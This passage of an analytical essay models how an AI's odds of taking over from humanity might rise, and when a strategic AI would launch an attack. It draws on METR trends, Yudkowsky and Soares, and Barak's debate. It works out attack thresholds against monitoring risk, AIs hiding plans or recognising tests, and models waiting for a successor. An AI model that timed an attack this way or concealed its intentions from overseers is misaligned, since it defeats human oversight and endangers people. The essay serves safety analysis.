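$$T = d \log_2 W$$

because $\log_2 W$ is the number of doublings that multiply strength by $W$. A single battle with $r = 1$, whose width is 81, takes a little over six doublings. The table converts this and three other contests into months, for two assumed doubling times.

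| Contest, with $r = 1$ in each battle | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Months if strength doubles every 6 months | Months if it doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battle | 6.3 | 38 | 152 |
| 32-step chain | 4.5 | 27 | 108 |
| Majority of 101 battles, correlation 0.1 | 2.6 | 16 | 63 |
| Majority of 101 independent battles | 0.7 | 4.4 | 18 |

All these times are inversely proportional to the exponent, so $r = 2$ halves them. Hwang's two estimates of the exponent from historical battles, 0.70 and 3.42, would change the single-battle figure to about nine doublings and fewer than two, respectively.

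The choice of 10% and 90% as cutoffs matters most for the chain, in which the AI needs all 32 steps. Its chance of winning rises from 1% to 10% in about one doubling, but takes 3.4 doublings to rise from 90% to 99%. With a six-month doubling time, the first rise would take about six months and the second, much later, would take about 20 months.

Chess shows how differently the same steady progress can look. Andy Jones of Anthropic puts the improvement of chess programs at about 50 rating points a year over four decades. In the Elo rating system, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so going from a 10% to a 90% chance in one game takes about 760 points, or 15 years. In a match of 101 independent games it takes about 90 points, or less than two years. (This ignores draws. By Jones's account, grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against computers to losing 90% in only ten years, somewhat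 faster than the formula implies.)

### What sets the pace

No one has measured the relative strength of AIs and humans. A measure would have to combine the number of AI copies, their skill, their money, the machines they control and the people willing to help them, then compare these with what humanity could bring to a conflict. The two doubling times in the table are therefore only illustrations.

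The best-known published trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and tracks the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In the discussion of his post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, read this trend as a doubling every six months, or a fourfold increase each year. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

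Using either number as the doubling time of relative strength would be a mistake. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, warns that doubling the length of tasks an AI can complete doesn't even double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Some tasks are also worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, while METR's headline figure is for tasks it completes half the time.

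The link between task length and strength in a conflict is even less certain. If strength grew with the square root of task length, for example, and task length doubled every six months, strength would double every twelve months. Strength could grow faster than task length if a longer task length let AIs do something entirely new, such as run their own data centres.

Defenders will use AI too, which slows the change in relative strength. Barak argues that continuous progress also strengthens a society of humans working with AI, both in its defences and in its research on controlling AI. If the AIs attempting takeover double their strength every $d_A$ months and the defenders double theirs every $d_B$ months, relative strength doubles every $d$ months, where

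$$\frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{d_A} - \frac{1}{d_B}$$

The same AIs could therefore fit either column of months in the table, depending on how fast the defenders grow stronger. If the AIs' strength doubles every six months and the defenders' doesn't grow at all, $d$ is 6. If the defenders' strength doubles every eight months, $d$ is 24, and the single-battle transition takes more than twelve years instead of about three. If both sides double every six months, the odds never change. But the defenders' ability to slow the transition depends on their own AIs remaining loyal, since any that switched sides would weaken the defence and strengthen the attack.

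An AI's strength may also grow in jumps. If a company releases a new model every six months, each with twice the relative strength of the last, one model might have 0.75 times the strength of its opponents and the next 1.5 times. In a single battle with $r = 1$, the chance of victory would rise from 43% to 60%. If victory required winning a majority of 101 independent battles, it would jump from 7% to 98%, and no model would have middling odds. A feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs would shorten the doubling time over time, so even a formula that fits the early stages could greatly overestimate the time left.

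### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think the length of the transition matters much less than whether alignment holds through it. Alignment means giving an AI goals that fit what people want. Developers have to align an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment must still hold once it is strong enough to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares call these periods "before" and "after". Developers can learn from failures in the "before" period, but a failure in the "after" period would leave nobody to learn from it.

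Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing how a co-worker would behave as dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. He knows the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers also could not easily fool an AI into believing it had a real chance of taking over, because they would need a theory of how its mind works, and that theory would be untested in the situation that mattered.

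Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that people would have to solve alignment on the "first critical try". He didn't claim there that people couldn't overcome the difficulties even with a century to work on them.

They think continuous progress doesn't remove the problem. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to their book, gives the example of nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more, although the underlying physics is the same. They think AI will probably cross such thresholds, but say their conclusion doesn't depend on it. In their view, the possibility of a threshold mainly means people have to act earlier. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, adds that the book's takeover story deliberately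 uses AIs that can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost power.

When the odds rise steeply, it is fairly accurate to divide time into before and after an AI could take over. With 101 independent battles and a six-month doubling time, an AI goes from an even chance to a 99% chance in four months. In one battle with $r = 1$, the same change takes 40 months, so people who agreed about an AI's strength could still disagree by years about when it became able to take over. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties a critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. When the odds rise gradually, the date of that point depends heavily on what probability counts as "could".

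If an AI's odds of winning rise gradually, the claim that there is only one try is weaker, because an AI that attacks with a 20% chance of winning will probably fail and people can study what happened. Gradual odds don't weaken the claim that alignment has to carry over to new conditions, since an AI that behaves well when its chance is 1% may behave differently at 60%, whether it gets there in a few months or several years. A slow transition gives people more time to notice the change and more models to study, but they also spend longer facing a serious chance of losing.

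*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if progress is continuous, overseers can use that time to notice a critical variable rising more steeply and slow or halt development. They would have no such chance if progress truly jumped. Watching a variable helps only if it is closely related to the AI's odds of winning. In the steep example, the AI's chance rises from 10% to 90% while its strength grows by just two thirds, which would look like a few months of ordinary progress to overseers who tracked strength.

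### Would smaller failures come first?

Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event. The skills it would require, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, are likely to mature at different times, and it isn't clear how much an AI would have to control to count as having taken over. He asks whether controlling one company would be enough, or controlling North Korea, since other countries might not risk a nuclear war to take it back.

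He also expects that AIs with a tendency to pursue their own goals in secret would reveal it by causing larger and larger harms, long before they could take over the world. Current AIs aren't perfect at anything, so he doubts they would be perfect at hiding their intentions. But he also thinks people might explain the failures away or fix them badly, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

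Whether smaller failures come first depends less on the width of the transition than on the distance between the midpoints for different goals. If seizing a company takes one sixteenth of the relative strength that seizing the world takes, an AI would have an even chance against the company four doublings of relative strength before it had an even chance against the world. With a six-month doubling time, that gap is two years, whether the odds rise steeply or gradually.

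Steep odds would make such a failure a safer warning. If each goal required winning a majority of 101 independent battles, an AI could be nearly certain to seize the company while having almost no chance of taking over the world. In a single battle with $r = 1$, an AI with an 80% chance against the company would already have a 20% chance against the world. Barak's argument therefore doesn't depend on gradual odds, though it does require AIs that want the smaller prizes or make mistakes, and people who respond to the warning.

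The AIs might not show their intentions. One commenter on Barak's post supposed that AIs above a certain level of ability could reliably hide their plans, while takeover became possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs below the first level, which might be a poor guide to the rest because they can't hide their plans. In the same discussion, one of Barak's co-authors on a study of AI deception expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models became better at recognising tests, which would look like progress. People would then have little evidence of the AIs' intentions, even if a slow rise in strength between the two levels gave them time to look for it.

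Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would develop secret goals, care only about ruling the world and then wait for a later model to do it. This objection is strongest if models have different goals, because a model that waited would give up its own chance in favor of a successor with different goals.

### Why gradual odds can still produce a sudden attack

Nina Panickssery pointed out that the path from failure to success could be continuous, because an AI could be more or less likely to succeed. A commenter in the discussion of Barak's post gave a simple model in which an AI's chance of takeover rises by one percentage point a day and the AI attacks only once that chance passes some threshold. If the threshold is 23%, everything looks calm for 22 days, and on day 23 the AI launches an all-out attack.

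The attack would come suddenly even though the AI's odds of winning would rise gradually. People who watched only for attempts would see none until the odds reached the threshold, when the risk of a takeover would jump from zero to 23% in a day.

An AI whose chance of winning rises by one percentage point a day goes from 10% to 90% in 80 days. That is fast, since even a contest decided by the majority of 101 independent battles takes about four and a half months to cover that range with a six-month doubling time. But the same sudden attack can happen at the slowest rates in the table. In a single battle with $r = 1$, an AI that attacks when its chance reaches 40% would do so more than fifteen months after its chance was 10%. In the final weeks before the attack, its chance would be rising by only about a tenth of a point a day.

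The commenter also imagined a cautious company that tricks the AI into overestimating its chance by five points. The AI would then attack on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and the company would probably contain it and could study what went wrong. With a six-month doubling time, a five-point error at this stage would bring the attack forward by about eleven weeks if a single battle decided the contest, but by only nine days if the AI had to win a majority of 101 battles.

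This plan has several problems, most of which the commenter recognised:

- An AI that waited for a 99% chance would still have a 94% chance when the trick worked.
- Nobody knows what threshold an AI would use, or whether it would use one. An AI might instead try harder as its chance grew, which the commenter considered a terrible strategy for the AI, since people would see its feeble early efforts.
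- The company would need to measure the AI's own estimate of its chance to know whether the trick was working. The commenter gave roughly even odds that this kind of mind-reading would become possible.
- Repeating the experiment could be dangerous. Five attempts with an independent 18% chance each would give the AI a 63% chance of at least one success. If the same cause decided all five, the chance would stay at 18%.

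Barak replied that the model assumes an AI that cares only about escaping and taking over. He also noted that with many copies of an AI, and several companies' AIs of similar ability, some attempts might be detected even if every AI calculated its odds correctly.

An AI's threshold may itself depend on how steep the odds are. Suppose an AI cares only about its chance of eventually taking over, and in each month that it waits there is a steady risk $h$ that people will discover and disable it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as its chance of victory grows by a larger percentage each month than the risk of discovery. In a single battle with $r = 1$, the chance $p$ grows at a rate of $(1-p)\ln 2/d$ a month. The AI should therefore attack once its chance reaches

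$$p^* = 1 - \frac{hd}{\ln 2}$$

With a six-month doubling time and a 5% monthly risk, the threshold is 57%. The table compares it with the corresponding threshold for a majority of 101 independent battles.

| Monthly risk of discovery | Chance at which the AI attacks, one battle | Chance at which it attacks, majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 57% | 96% |
| 10% | 13% | 91% |

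When the odds are steep, waiting a little longer improves an AI's chance so much that it has good reason to wait until victory is nearly certain, and closer monitoring hardly changes this. When the odds are gradual, doubling the monthly risk of discovery from 5% to 10% makes the AI attack earlier, when it would probably fail instead of probably succeed. Monitoring that makes an AI rush is therefore much more useful if the odds are gradual, even when it doesn't catch the AI before it acts.

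These thresholds are for an AI that knows its own odds and gains nothing from waiting except a better chance later. An AI that also valued its present position would wait longer, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

### Several AIs with different odds

Rival AIs would probably attack at different times, because they would differ in strength, goals and willingness to take risks. Suppose ten AIs have the same chance of success at any given time, and each attacks once that chance reaches its own threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 90%. The lowest of the ten thresholds is about 17% on average, so the first attempt would usually fail and could serve as a warning.

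The amount of warning depends on how long the AI spends between hopeless and near-certain odds. If its strength relative to its opponents doubles every six months, its chance of winning a single battle with $r = 1$ takes nearly 14 months to rise from 17% to 50%. If it must win a majority of 101 independent battles of this kind, the same rise takes about seven weeks. Governments might agree on new controls in 14 months, but seven weeks would barely be enough for an investigation.

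Rivalry also gives a weaker AI a reason to hurry. If its developer will soon replace it, or a stronger AI with different aims may take control first, waiting risks more than discovery by humans. An AI with a 5% monthly risk of discovery and another 5% monthly risk of losing its chance to a rival would behave like the AI in the last row of the table above. It would attack at a 13% chance of victory if the contest were a single battle, but would still wait for a 91% chance if it had to win a majority of 101 battles.

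That effect disappears if the AIs are willing to let one another win. Another commenter asked Barak to suppose that each model was indifferent between taking over itself and having a later model do so. Each model would then lose nothing by being replaced, so it could wait for a stronger successor. The number of companies building AI is therefore a poor guide to how many early attempts to expect. Ten models with conflicting aims might make more early attempts than a thousand that shared one aim, because the thousand could wait until they were confident of winning together.

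If a weaker AI attacked and failed, the response could matter more under steep odds than under gradual ones. Suppose the strongest remaining AI has 1.5 times its opponents' strength, and the failed attack leads people to double their defences, which cuts the AI's relative strength to 0.75. Its chance of victory in a single battle with $r = 1$ falls from 60% to 43%, but its chance of winning a majority of 101 independent battles of this kind falls from 98% to 7%. In both cases, if the AI's relative strength went on doubling every six months, it would return to 1.5 after six months.
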